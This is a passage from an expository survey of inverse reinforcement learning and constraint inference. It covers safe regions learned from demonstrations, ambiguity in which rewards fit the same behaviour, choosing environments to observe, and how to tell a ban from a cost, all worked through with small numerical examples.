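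### Safe regions without rewards

Lindner and colleagues do without rewards altogether. They describe each policy by its feature averages, the expected discounted totals of features such as speeding or driving too close:

f(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ f(sₜ,aₜ) ]

They assume that every cost is a weighted sum of these features, with weights φ, so that a policy is safe if φ·f(π) ≤ d for each cost and its budget d. The observer knows neither φ nor d. But suppose two demonstrators are safe, and someone behaves like the first with probability λ and like the second otherwise. The expected cost is

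λ φ·f(π₁) + (1 − λ) φ·f(π₂) ≤ λd + (1 − λ)d = d

so the mixture is safe too, whatever the weights and budgets are. The same holds for any number of demonstrators. On a plot of their feature averages, the guaranteed safe region is the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make around the points.

Suppose three drivers all keep the rules. Per trip, Ana averages 1 minute of speeding and 1 of driving too close, Ben averages 4 and 1, and Cara averages 1 and 4. Plotted on a graph, these averages form the corners of a triangle. A driver who averages 2 minutes of each is at its centre and is certainly safe, because those averages are an equal mixture of the other three. A driver who averages 3 minutes of each is outside the triangle. A rule of "at most 4 minutes of each" would allow this, but a rule of "at most 5 minutes in total" would not. Ana, Ben and Cara satisfy both rules, so their driving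 doesn't show which one applies.

A driver who never does either is also outside the triangle. The method doesn't assume that less speeding is safer, so it can't guarantee that perfect driving is safe until someone demonstrates it. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger region can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions.

If the observer can assume that each driver did the best they could within the rules, then some behaviour must be forbidden. Ben preferred his own driving to Ana's, so he must value speeding. He also preferred it to Cara's, so he values a minute of speeding at least as much as a minute of driving too close. He would have liked six minutes of speeding and none of driving too close even more, so a rule must have prevented it. The earlier argument also inferred a rule from a better option passed up, but here the observer has learned enough about Ben's reward from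 the other drivers.

The same reasoning gives an absurd result for Ana. She preferred her driving to Ben's and Cara's, so she must dislike both speeding and driving too close, and would have preferred to do neither. If she could have driven like that, the observer must conclude that a rule forbade it. More likely, she was careless for a minute. The safe region avoids this problem because it requires the demonstrators to be safe but not to be good at what they are doing.

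The region grows as more people give demonstrations. If new tasks resemble the demonstrated ones and the demonstrators are optimal, the learner eventually loses nothing by staying inside it. If the true safe region has four corners, Lindner and colleagues' formula requires about 350 demonstrations to be 95% sure that the learner will lose nothing on the next task. For Boltzmann-rational demonstrators with β = 1, γ = 0.9 and two features, their formula gives about two billion, a bound too loose to be of practical use.

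In simulations, the method needed far fewer demonstrations. At a road junction, it performed well after about 200. It learned from cars turning left and right and could then drive straight on safely. When its optimiser found no policy inside the safe region, the car stopped before the junction and waited. The IRL methods usually avoided crashes, but they violated speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the reward. On grids that limited how often the agent could visit certain squares, all the IRL methods broke the rules, including one that was given every demonstrator's reward.

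Kim and colleagues object that a learner confined to mixtures of old behaviour can't generalise and may do very badly on a new task. They are partly right, because if the new reward is a weighted sum of the same features, the best point in the region is always a corner, and the learner can do no better than the most suitable demonstrator. But a policy only has to match a mixture's feature averages, and it can use different actions to do so. This helped Lindner and colleagues' method stay safe when they changed how the environment worked, while copying the demonstrators' policies became unsafe.

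The guarantee also depends on the features. Suppose some cyclists pass a tree on the left and others on the right, and the only feature is sideways position. Riding straight into the tree then has the same average position as an even mix of the two routes. The guarantee also covers only expected costs, so someone who speeds for eight minutes on every second trip counts the same as someone who speeds for four minutes on every trip. This second problem doesn't arise with a budget of zero, because the average is zero only if nobody ever breaks the rule.

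### Learning preferences and rules together

A safe region shows what is allowed but not what anyone wants. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, try to learn both from a mixed set of trajectories with no labels to show who produced them. They assume K types of people, who have different preferences but keep the same hard constraints C. If qₖ is the share of type k and wₖ its preference weights, the probability of a route τ that breaks no constraint is

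P(τ) = Σₖ qₖ exp(wₖ·f(τ)) / Z(C,wₖ)

where f(τ) gives the route's feature totals and Z(C,wₖ) is the sum of exp(wₖ·f) over all the routes that C permits.

The algorithm repeats three steps. First, it calculates how likely each trajectory is to have come from each type, much as the methods for clustering demonstrators do. It then adjusts each type's share and weights to fit the trajectories that probably belong to it. Finally, it adds bans using Scobee and Sastry's greedy method, with a similar stopping threshold, choosing only from states that nobody visited.

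This accounts for the roses, provided the rest of people's behaviour shows what they like. At β = 1, a detour favours a ban by only 1.37 to 1 if the person enjoys roses, but by 8.39 to 1 if they just want to save time. Most of the evidence for the ban therefore comes from the people it inconveniences.

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm on small grids with grass, rocks and water. One type of simulated agent preferred walking on grass and the other preferred rocks, and neither could enter the water. From ten trajectories of each type, the algorithm recovered both preferences and marked the water as forbidden. It also marked as forbidden several harmless squares that none of the trajectories had visited. The table compares the algorithm with two earlier methods on a 5-by-5 grid. The error is the mean squared difference between the true and inferred constraints.

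| Method | Error | Run time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, known reward | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Neural network, known reward | 0.36 | 8.90 |
| Shah and colleagues | 0.027 | 0.69 |

If each square is either forbidden or permitted, an error of 0.027 means the method gets fewer than one of the 25 squares wrong on average, while 0.25 means about six.

Recognising two types of people contributed little to the improvement over older methods. When Shah and colleagues ran their algorithm with K = 1, which treats everyone as having the same preferences, the error averaged 0.0267 over 50 runs. With K = 2 it was 0.0233, but results varied between runs by much more than that difference. Most of the improvement therefore probably comes from learning a reward instead of assuming one. Separating people by preference has not yet been shown to help, though it might on a task where their preferences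 lead them to behave more differently.

Learning both parts together also creates a new difficulty, because a dislike and a ban can explain the same behaviour. Suppose the algorithm first learns that people dislike grass by 10 units, which gives crossing the lawn a total penalty of 14, compared with 6 for walking round. The model then predicts that hardly anyone will cross, so adding a ban improves the fit by only about 0.0003. With the threshold of 0.05 that Shah and colleagues used in one test, the algorithm would never add the ban. If it found the ban first, the dislike would be unnecessary. In their grid test, the algorithm forbade water and also gave it a negative weight for both types.

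The user has to choose K in advance. Shah and colleagues suggest replacing it with a Dirichlet process, which groups people as the Chinese restaurant process does. They also hope to apply the method to cancer treatment, where all patients share the same toxicity limits, but some want to live as long as possible and others care more about quality of life.

### When someone breaks the rule

All three methods rely on the demonstrators to follow the rule, and a violation affects each method differently. If one person cuts across a corner of the lawn, neither Shah and colleagues' algorithm nor Scobee and Sastry's can ever mark the squares that person stepped on as forbidden.

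In Lindner and colleagues' method, a demonstration that violates a constraint enlarges the region inferred to be safe. Suppose the limit on speeding is 4 minutes, and a fourth driver averages 10 minutes of speeding and 1 minute of driving too close. The method now guarantees that a trip halfway between this driver's and Ben's is safe, although it includes 7 minutes of speeding. Lindner and colleagues name the assumption that demonstrations are safe as one of the method's main limitations.

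Kim and colleagues' single-task version handles violations better because it caps the learner's expected cost at the experts' own. If the experts break the rule on one trip in twenty, the learner may do so about as often. The multi-task version handles violations less well, since one group of experts who regularly break the rule can remove it from the candidates for everyone.

Someone who is exempt from a rule, such as a gardener allowed on the lawn, affects constraint inference in the same way as someone who breaks it. *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) addresses this case, in which groups follow different rules. In its example, lorries must keep a greater distance than cars, but a data set of vehicle tracks may not record which vehicles are lorries. The algorithm estimates how often each type of driver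 visits each state and takes each action there, then assigns every trajectory to the type it fits best. It judges whole trajectories because different types often behave alike. It then infers a separate constraint for each type, trains a policy under each constraint, and repeats the process until the policies reproduce the demonstrations.

Qiao and colleagues assume that the types want the same things and differ in their rules, whereas Shah and colleagues assume the reverse. Suppose half of a family's visitors cross the lawn and half walk round it. An observer using Shah and colleagues' method could only conclude that half of them dislike grass, while one using Qiao and colleagues' method would conclude that half are not allowed on it. The routes are the same in both cases, so the observer would need other information to decide between them, such as whether the owner had asked some visitors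 to keep off.

### Imitation without a stated rule

A learner can also try to stay safe without inferring the rule. In *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025) train an agent to maximize reward while keeping its choices within a set distance of the experts'. An agent that visits dangerous states about as rarely as the experts do should incur about as little cost.

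Their next method, presented in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), allows the agent more freedom. It trains a classifier to estimate how much a state resembles the demonstrated ones. In familiar states, the agent learns from the task reward, which the observer has to know. In unfamiliar states, it receives a penalty instead, and the algorithm discourages it from valuing an action more highly than a comparable demonstrated one. Since actions that lead back to familiar states score better, the agent can also learn to recover after leaving them.

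Human demonstrators in this study steered simulated robots with a keyboard and never broke a rule. Each learner had 40 demonstrations per task. The table gives the average cost of rule-breaking, with the reward in brackets.

| Learner | Reach a goal | Circle | Press buttons | Push an object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrators | 0 (11.4) | 0 (24.3) | 0 (14.1) | 0 (7.5) |
| Reward only, no safety | 49 (27.5) | 392 (58.8) | 299 (19.5) | 245 (1.5) |
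| Distribution over constraints | 63 (21.9) | 5 (26.3) | 35 (−14.1) | 56 (−9.1) |
| New method | 34 (5.3) | 29 (27.1) | 70 (−3.8) | 57 (−0.6) |

The third row shows the method that did best in the motorway benchmark. On the first task it broke the rules more than a learner that ignored safety, and on the last two tasks its rewards collapsed. The new method was more consistent but still far less safe than the people it learned from, and it lost reward overall on the last two tasks. The new method also produces no explicit constraint that a robot could apply to a task with a different reward.

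## Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

More demonstrations can correct some mistakes, such as inferring that a garden is off limits because nobody happened to enter it. But even with unlimited demonstrations, many reward functions would usually fit the behaviour equally well. These functions make up the feasible reward set. A reward is identifiable if the others in the set differ from it only in harmless ways.

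Several kinds of ambiguity about the reward, none caused by human error, remain even if there are no hidden constraints and the observer knows the demonstrator's planner, which maps a person's reward function to their behaviour. For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, knowing the planner includes knowing β and γ.

### Where the ambiguity comes from

A constant reward function, such as the all-zero one that Ng and Russell noted, fits anything a perfect demonstrator does. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no series of experiments can rule it out, because someone who doesn't care what happens may behave exactly like someone who does. Under the Boltzmann model, a person with nothing to gain chooses at random, so behaviour that isn't random can rule out a constant reward.

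Multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes only the units. Adding the same amount to the reward for every step also leaves the best behaviour unchanged, provided the task never ends or all routes have the same number of steps. If the task ends on arrival, a bonus for every step rewards longer routes. Amin and Singh regard rewards that differ in these ways as the same incentives in different units. If the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, an observer who knows β can also work out the scale, because larger rewards make choices more reliable.

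Behaviour also provides no evidence about rewards in states the demonstrator can't reach. A perfect demonstrator leaves even more states unvisited, because they never enter a state without a reason. The rewards in those states could take almost any value that wouldn't have given the demonstrator a reason to enter.

The most troublesome ambiguity is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward to

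R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where the reward may now depend on the next state s′. The demonstrator collects the potential of a state on arrival and pays it back on departure. Over a whole route everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, which is the same for every route from there. (States that end the task have a potential of zero.) The comparison between routes is therefore unchanged, although the rewards for single steps may look completely different.

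### What one environment can reveal

The engineer Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether one could recover the costs behind an optimal policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give an exact answer for demonstrators who sometimes choose worse actions. They use the version of the Boltzmann model with a smoothed maximum. If π(a|s) is the observed probability of action a in state s, the rewards that fit are

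R(s,a) = (1/β) ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′)

where v can be any function of the state. It represents how much the demonstrator expects to gain from each state onwards, and behaviour doesn't reveal it. Every guess about v gives exactly one reward function that fits the behaviour perfectly. Two such functions always differ by potential shaping, averaged over the possible next states.

Many rewards fit the same behaviour because a reward function has more values than the policy can determine. On Michini and How's grid, with 400 squares and nine actions, the reward function has 3,600 values, one for each action in each square. The policy gives only eight independent numbers per square, because the nine action probabilities must add up to one. Those 3,200 numbers leave 400 reward values free, one for each square.

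*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proves that the original Boltzmann formula leaves the same ambiguity. It also shows that a perfect demonstrator reveals less about the reward than an imperfect one. If someone always takes the better of two routes, we learn only which is better, but if they take it 73% of the time, we can also work out how much better it is. This works only if the formula is exactly right about how often people make mistakes of each size.

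### Two corridors

A small example shows how shaping can do harm. A person at S can take the left corridor to room L or the right corridor to room R. Each room has one exit, where the task ends. The person likes the right corridor, so taking it has a reward of 1, and everything else has a reward of 0. With β = 1 and no discounting, they go right with probability e/(e + 1), or about 73%.

Now give L a potential of 5:

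| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left corridor | 0 | 5 |
| Right corridor | 1 | 1 |
| Leaving L | 0 | −5 |
| Leaving R | 0 | 0 |

The left route still totals 0 and the right route 1, so both reward functions predict that the person will go right 73% of the time. We therefore can't tell them apart, however many walks through this building we observe.

Suppose builders then redirect the left corridor so that it also leads to R. The true reward still favours the right corridor by 1, and the person still takes it 73% of the time. Under the shaped reward, the left corridor is worth 5, and that 5 is no longer subtracted at room L. A robot using this reward would go left 98% of the time.

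The observer mistakenly attached the 5 to the action "left", when it was really a reward for arriving in L. Recorded that way, the 5 would have disappeared when the corridor moved. Shaping in this form leaves optimal behaviour unchanged in every environment. But a reward that depends on the next state introduces a new ambiguity. Nobody had ever seen the left corridor lead to R, so the observer can assign that outcome any reward, including 5.

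### Which uses can tolerate it

Skalse and colleagues treat an ambiguity as harmless for a given use if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same answer. The ambiguity from potential shaping is harmless if the aim is to find the best policy in the environment where the demonstrations took place. An observer who wants a robot to do well in the original building can use either the true reward or the shaped one.

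The shaped reward fails the test if the aim is to learn what the person likes, because it makes the left corridor worth five times as much as the right one, which is false. Shaping also undermines comparisons between starting points. Suppose some visitors start at the front gate and others at the back, and nobody chooses which. Raising the potential of the back gate lowers the total reward for every route that starts there without changing anyone's behaviour, so we can't tell from behaviour which gate a visitor would rather start from.

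The most serious failure occurs when an inferred reward is transferred to a new environment, and even a small change in the environment can cause it. Suppose an action leads to one outcome 90% of the time and to another 10% of the time, and neither has any value. Rewards of −100 for the first and 900 for the second average to zero, so they fit the behaviour too. If the probabilities shift to 89% and 11%, these rewards make the action appear to be worth 10. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards can depend on the next state, the old behaviour places no constraint on the expected reward of any action whose effects have changed.

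This is a worst case, and few people would take seriously a reward of 900 for an outcome that seems not to matter. But they would reject it for reasons that aren't in the data. Skalse and colleagues also find that other sources of information about rewards mostly leave similar ambiguities if they all concern the same environment, so watching the demonstrator in a different environment is a more promising remedy.

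### Adding a second environment

Cao and colleagues prove that two environments can be enough. The demonstrators must have the same reward function, but may differ in their discount factors or in what their actions lead to. Write γ and T for the first environment and γ̃ and T̃ for the second. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if the equation

w(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′|s,a) w̃(s′)

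can hold for every state and action only when at least one of the functions w and w̃ is constant. The left side is a change to the reward that is invisible in the first environment, and the right side is one that is invisible in the second. The condition therefore says that, apart from adding a constant, nothing can hide in both. On the 400-square grid there are 3,600 equations for 800 unknowns, so the condition will usually hold if actions have sufficiently varied effects.

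In the corridor example, watching the person after the rebuilding refutes the shaped reward, which predicts that they will go left 98% of the time, when in fact they go right 73% of the time. Watching a less patient person in the original building would also refute it. Someone with γ = 0.5 counts the −5 for leaving L as −2.5, so the shaped reward predicts that they will go left 82% of the time. Under the true reward, they would go right 73% of the time, as a patient person does.

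Even so, neither pair quite meets the condition. Adding 10 to the reward for leaving either room doesn't change any choice in these cases, because everyone has to leave one room or the other.

A deadline can also separate immediate rewards from later ones, because the demonstrator's choices change as there is less future left to plan for. Cao and colleagues prove that a deadline identifies the reward up to a constant if the reward doesn't change with time, the observer knows what the final state is worth, and certain conditions on movement between states hold. For example, a deadline d + 1 steps away is enough if each action always has the same result in a given state, the demonstrator can wait in the starting state, and every state can be reached from there within d steps. On an open 20-by-20 grid with moves in eight directions, a demonstrator starting from a corner would need a deadline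 of 20 steps. The observer has to know how the demonstrator would behave at every moment, which takes many repetitions.

All these results assume unlimited data. With limited data, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the inferred reward if the two environments are nearly alike. Using different discount factors also requires finding people who want exactly the same things but differ in patience, and knowing how patient each of them is.

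### Choosing the environment

An observer who can design environments can make them differ in useful ways. Amin and Singh first consider an experimenter with unlimited control over what actions do. They assume that the demonstrator is perfect, that rewards depend only on the state, and that the experimenter can see what the demonstrator would do in every state.

The experimenter first pairs up the states and offers a choice between staying in one and moving to the other. Each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state, and a similar series finds the worst. For every remaining state, the experimenter then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The experimenter makes the next gamble less favourable if the demonstrator takes this one, and more favourable if they stay. The α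 at which the demonstrator would be indifferent gives the state's value on a scale from the worst state to the best.

The number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. For 400 states and an error of 1% of the range, about 25 are enough: nine to find the best state, nine to find the worst, and seven rounds of gambles. These experiments recover the reward up to scale and an added constant, unless the demonstrator is indifferent between all the states.

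Amin and Singh acknowledge that nobody can rearrange the world so freely. In their more realistic setting, the experimenter has a fixed list of environments and each time chooses the one guaranteed to remove the largest volume from the feasible reward set. This greedy rule needs about 23 experiments (5 × ln 100) to come within 1% of the total volume of what the best possible strategy could guarantee in five.

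They tried this on a 10-by-10 grid where the experimenter could build walls. One square had a reward of 10 and five had a reward of 1. With only one arrangement of walls, the largest error in the inferred rewards was more than 5, even with the best arrangement and settings they found. Walls help because they make the agent weigh reward against distance. Suppose γ = 0.8 and the agent goes to a square four steps away instead of its favourite square, which the walls have made eleven steps away. Ignoring any rewards along the way, the nearer square must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or 21%, as much as the favourite.

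### Guarantees with limited demonstrations

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) chooses environments for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator and proves how many demonstrations the learner needs. It assumes the learner knows the demonstrator's rationality parameter, β, and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. An environment is informative about a set of weights if a small change to those weights would noticeably change the demonstrator's behaviour there.

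The method first goes through the available environments in turn, because a poor estimate of the reward can't be used to identify which environments are informative. It then repeatedly collects demonstrations in the environment that would add the most new information.

Villin and colleagues measure the reward lost by planning with the learned reward instead of the true one. After the warm-up, the loss in the worst available environment falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the total number of demonstrations. The number of environments affects the length of the warm-up but not this rate. The guarantee holds only if the warm-up takes up at most half the rounds and the learner does not request too many demonstrations at once.

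In a new environment, an extra loss may remain from parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal. More demonstrations in those environments can't reduce it. If the demonstrator chooses less well than assumed, there is a further error proportional to the reward they lose as a result.

The table shows each method's worst loss over 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100, on random tasks with 20 states and five actions. Each method received 100 demonstrations, and the methods that used several environments had ten to choose from.

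| Method | Environments evenly different | Environments unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Actively choosing environments matters most when some of them are nearly redundant. The last two rows show that a reward learned from demonstrations in one environment transferred worse than a simple copy of the demonstrator's choices. This complicates the usual argument for IRL, which is that a reward transfers better than a policy.

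In a second test, with 100 random mazes, the active method without a warm-up needed only 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that took 100 when the learner went through the mazes in turn. This is the method's most impressive result, but the guarantee doesn't cover it because the proof needs the warm-up. With the warm-up, the active method caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A demonstrator who wanders at random in such a maze reveals that all the reachable squares are equally good.

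### How much data the rest needs

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how quickly an observer can learn the identifiable part of a reward, again assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Earlier proofs showed that the gap between predicted and actual behaviour shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so halving the gap could take four times as much data. The new proof gives a rate of 1/n, so doubling the data is enough. When each action has only one possible outcome and the model is correct, no method can make the squared error in the weights fall faster than 1/n.

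In that case, the KL divergence between the demonstrator's routes and the predicted ones is about d/(2n) for large n, where d is now the number of features. With five features and 100 demonstrations, it is about 0.025. But this rate applies only to weight changes that affect behaviour. After a million walks through the original building, an observer would know very precisely that the right route is worth 1 more than the left, but nothing about how much of that difference comes from the corridors and how much from the rooms.

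### Choosing one reward from the set

A robot can often observe behaviour in only one environment but still has to act in another. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort the existing approaches into three groups. Most methods pick any reward that fits the observed behaviour, without ensuring that it will work in the new environment. Others look for the policy that loses least under the worst reward in a bounded part of the feasible set, but this policy can be overly cautious and is generally hard to compute. A third group averages over the rewards that fit.

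Lazzati and Metelli prefer averaging. They define a bounded set of rewards so that every policy gets equal weight, and find simple formulas for the average over that set. For a perfect demonstrator, the average reward is 1 for each action the demonstrator took and 0 for the alternatives in the same state. For the smoothed Boltzmann model, it is ln π(a|s), which, apart from scale, is Cao and colleagues' formula with v = 0.

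These formulas are easy to use, but they amount to little more than "do what the demonstrator did". In the corridor example, the average reward is −0.31 for the right corridor, −1.31 for the left corridor and 0 for leaving either room. This attributes the whole preference to the corridors, which happens to be correct. Suppose instead that the person went right because R has a good view. After the rebuilding, both corridors would lead to the view and the person would have no preference, but a robot using the average reward would still go right 73% of the time.

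Lazzati and Metelli's simulations show the same tendency. They moved the task to a grid where each arrow action sent the agent the opposite way. In the squares the demonstrator had visited, the learned policy repeated the demonstrator's actions as much as possible, even though these now led somewhere else.

An observer needs little data to compute the average reward when the demonstrator is perfect. If the demonstrator visits 60 states, and the rarest appears in a tenth of the demonstrations, 71 demonstrations give a 95% chance of finding the average exactly, provided that each has at least as many steps as the task has states. For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator in a task with 60 states and nine actions, the least likely of which has a probability of 1%, the bound for an accuracy of 0.1 is more than 400 million demonstrations. This case needs more data because the observer has to estimate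 the logarithms of small probabilities, but the real requirement is probably much lower than the bound.

Another way to choose a reward is by least squares. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) first estimate the demonstrator's policy and then pick a single reward that fits it, with the least-squares rule giving more weight to the states and actions the demonstrator visits most. They prove how quickly the estimate approaches this reward, even when the data come from one long recording instead of separate demonstrations. They note that the rule only selects a representative of the feasible set, so the ambiguity remains.

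*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) uses a convention common in economics. The observer fixes the average reward in each state for some reference way of choosing actions, for instance by setting the reward for one action to zero in every state. This constraint, called an anchor, leaves only one reward that fits the behaviour. In the corridor example, anchoring the reward in both rooms at zero again attributes all the reward to the corridors.

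Hao and colleagues' main contribution is a method for estimating the reward and planning with it together, once an anchor has been chosen. Estimating the reward in the old environment and then planning with it in the new one carries errors from the first step into the second. Their method instead treats both steps as a single minimax problem, in which one part of the algorithm searches for values that satisfy the planning equations and another searches for places where those equations fail to hold. This cancels the first-order effect of one important kind of error, so halving that error cuts its remaining effect to about a quarter instead of a half. A simulation of sepsis treatment supported the theory. But with unlimited data, both procedures converge on the same answer, so solving the problems together can't correct a wrong anchor.

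### What a prior does

Bayesian IRL also favours some reward functions over others, through its prior. Two reward functions that predict the same behaviour assign the same probability to every possible record of it. Bayes' theorem therefore multiplies their prior probabilities by the same factor, and the odds between them stay as the prior set them.

Suppose that, under the observer's prior, the four rewards in the corridor example are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The prior odds then favour the true reward over the shaped one by e²⁵, or about 72 billion, to 1, because the shaped reward contains a 5 and a −5. With a standard deviation of 5, the odds are only 2.7 to 1. In both cases, even ten million walks through the original building would not change the odds.

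Even a flat prior over rewards can favour some policies over others, as Lazzati and Metelli prove. Suppose the left corridor leads to a room with nine exits and the right corridor to a room with one, and only the exits carry rewards. If each exit's reward is equally likely to be anything between −1 and 1, the best exit is on the left with probability 90%. Before seeing the person move, the observer therefore expects them to go left. Lazzati and Metelli designed a set of rewards that prevents this, but they describe it as a mathematical tool, and because it depends on the environment, it can't represent a stable belief about what a person values.

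The posterior does at least retain the rival explanations. The normal prior gives equal weight to the person liking the right corridor and to their liking the view from R, and the odds stay even however long the observer watches the original building. If these were the only two explanations, the observer would predict that after the rebuilding the person will go right 62% of the time, halfway between the 73% implied by the corridor explanation and the 50% implied by the view explanation. Walks in the rebuilt building would begin to separate the two, with each walk to the right favouring the corridor by 1.46 to 1 and each walk to the left favouring the view by 1.86 to 1.

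## Telling a prohibition from a cost

Five detours round the lawn favour a ban over no ban by about 41,500 to 1, but they hardly distinguish a ban from a dislike. Suppose the person dislikes walking on grass by 5 units. Crossing then costs them 9 in total and walking round still costs 6, so at β = 1 they walk round with probability

1 / (1 + e⁻³) = 0.953

All five detours are certain under a ban, and they have a probability of 0.953⁵, or 78%, under the dislike. The detours therefore favour the ban by only about 1.3 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 would take 62 detours in a row. If the dislike were worth 10 units, reaching that ratio would take more than 24 years of daily walks.

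The observer learns much more when the cost of the detour changes. Suppose the owner digs up part of the path, and walking round now costs 12. The person who dislikes grass now crosses 95.3% of the time, while a person under a ban never does. One detour now favours the ban by 21 to 1, which is stronger evidence than 62 detours gave before. One crossing rules out the ban, provided that people never break bans. An observer that can choose where to watch, as Villin and colleagues' learner can, learns most where obeying the rule would have a high cost.

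Even a costly detour rules out only the weaker dislikes. Someone who dislikes grass by 10 units would still walk round it 88% of the time when the detour costs 12. Repeated detours show that the dislike, if that is the explanation, is probably at least as large as what crossing would have saved. No finite cost can rule out every possible dislike, but a robot would act differently under a ban than under a dislike of 1,000 units only on errands where crossing would save more than 1,000.

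These calculations rely on the Boltzmann model, in which everyone occasionally takes the worse option. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also consider demonstrators who never take poor options. In one such model, a person choosing between two options never picks one that is worse by a unit or more. Someone with a dislike of 5 would then never cross the lawn at the original costs, and an observer could not tell the dislike from a ban, however many walks they watched, unless the costs changed.

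### The price of a rule

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a general result about constraints and penalties. They study a demonstrator who maximises reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour, while keeping the expected discounted total of each cost cᵢ within a budget dᵢ. The bonus is an example of strictly convex regularisation, a term that leaves exactly one best policy. With the usual entropy bonus, this is the smoothed Boltzmann model with constraints added. The theorem says that the demonstrator behaves exactly like someone with no constraints and the reward

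R(s,a) − Σ λᵢ cᵢ(s,a)

where each multiplier λᵢ is zero or positive. The multiplier is the price of the constraint. It is just high enough to make a person who could break the rule freely choose to stay within the budget.

Suppose the person's rule is to cross the lawn on at most one walk in twenty. Without the rule, crossing would be better by 2 units. To bring the crossings down to 5% at β = 1, the price has to be

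λ = 2 + ln 19 = 4.94

A person with this budget therefore behaves just like a person with no budget who dislikes grass by 4.94 units.

The equivalence holds only while the costs stay the same. When walking round costs 12, crossing saves 8 units, and the multiplier that keeps crossings at 5% rises to 10.94. The person with the budget still crosses on one walk in twenty, but the person with the dislike now crosses on about nineteen in twenty. If a new gate cut the cost of walking round to 1, the multiplier would be zero, because the person would cross less than 5% of the time even without a rule. The multiplier depends on how much the person would gain by crossing, which depends on the environment.

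A ban is the limiting case in which the budget is zero. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it requires that the demonstrator can stay below every budget while still giving each action some chance. At the original costs, a budget of one crossing in a thousand corresponds to a penalty of 8.9, and one in a million to a penalty of 15.8. The penalty keeps rising as the budget shrinks, so no finite penalty is exactly equivalent to a ban.

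The theorem also depends on the bonus for varied behaviour. Without it, the constrained solution is still optimal under the penalised reward, but other policies may be optimal too, including some that break the rule. This is why no penalty could make the perfectly optimising parent in Lindner and colleagues' example keep to a fair coin toss for the front seat.

### What a constraint hides about the reward

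Constraint inference usually starts from a known reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour reverse this, assuming that the observer knows the cost functions and budgets and wants the reward. Their first main theorem describes every reward that fits. For the entropy bonus, these are

R(s,a) = (1/β) ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′) + Σ kᵢ cᵢ(s,a)

All but the last term come from Cao and colleagues' formula for behaviour without constraints, in which v represents potential shaping. In the last term, kᵢ can be any non-negative number if the demonstrator uses up budget i, and must be zero otherwise. The freedom in kᵢ adds to the ambiguity from shaping, because someone who has reached a limit would behave the same whether they wanted to go a little or a long way beyond it.

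For an observer who knows about the budget of one crossing in twenty, the formula with k = 0 makes crossing worth 2.94 less than walking round, as if the person avoided the grass by choice. With k = 4.94, crossing is worth 2 more, which is the true value. With k = 100, it is worth about 97 more, and only the rule keeps the person from crossing more often. Ordinary IRL ignores the rule, so it is limited to k = 0 and misses the true reward.

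The second main theorem says when a learned reward carries over to other environments. It covers every set of budgets, including ones so generous that they never matter, and all transition probabilities close to the original ones. Every reward that fits the demonstrations leads to the right behaviour in all these cases if and only if each of them has the form

R̂(s,a) = R(s,a) + constant

One direction is easy, since adding a constant to every reward doesn't change anyone's choices in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's model. For the other, they remove the constraints and show that there are always two sets of transition probabilities, as close to the original ones as required, that together reveal any difference between the learned and true rewards except a constant. If the reward function can take any form and the task has more than one state, the demonstrations never determine the rewards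 up to a constant.

The observer can avoid this problem by restricting the class of rewards. If the reward must be a weighted sum of known features, it is fully identifiable if no nonzero sum of those features could also arise from shaping and the cost functions. This condition fails if "on grass" is both a feature of the reward and the subject of the rule. The observer could leave grass out of the reward and learn how much the person values time from choices on routes without grass, but this settles the question by assuming that nobody dislikes grass. Checking the condition also requires knowing the constraints and the transition probabilities, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour list as a limitation.

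### Lifting the limits on a grid

The theory was tested on a grid of 36 squares. The agent moved as intended 90% of the time and otherwise moved to a random neighbouring square. Two squares carried a reward of 0.5, and the agent could spend at most 2% of its discounted time in each of two rectangular areas. The learners knew the demonstrator's behaviour exactly, so lack of data couldn't explain their errors.

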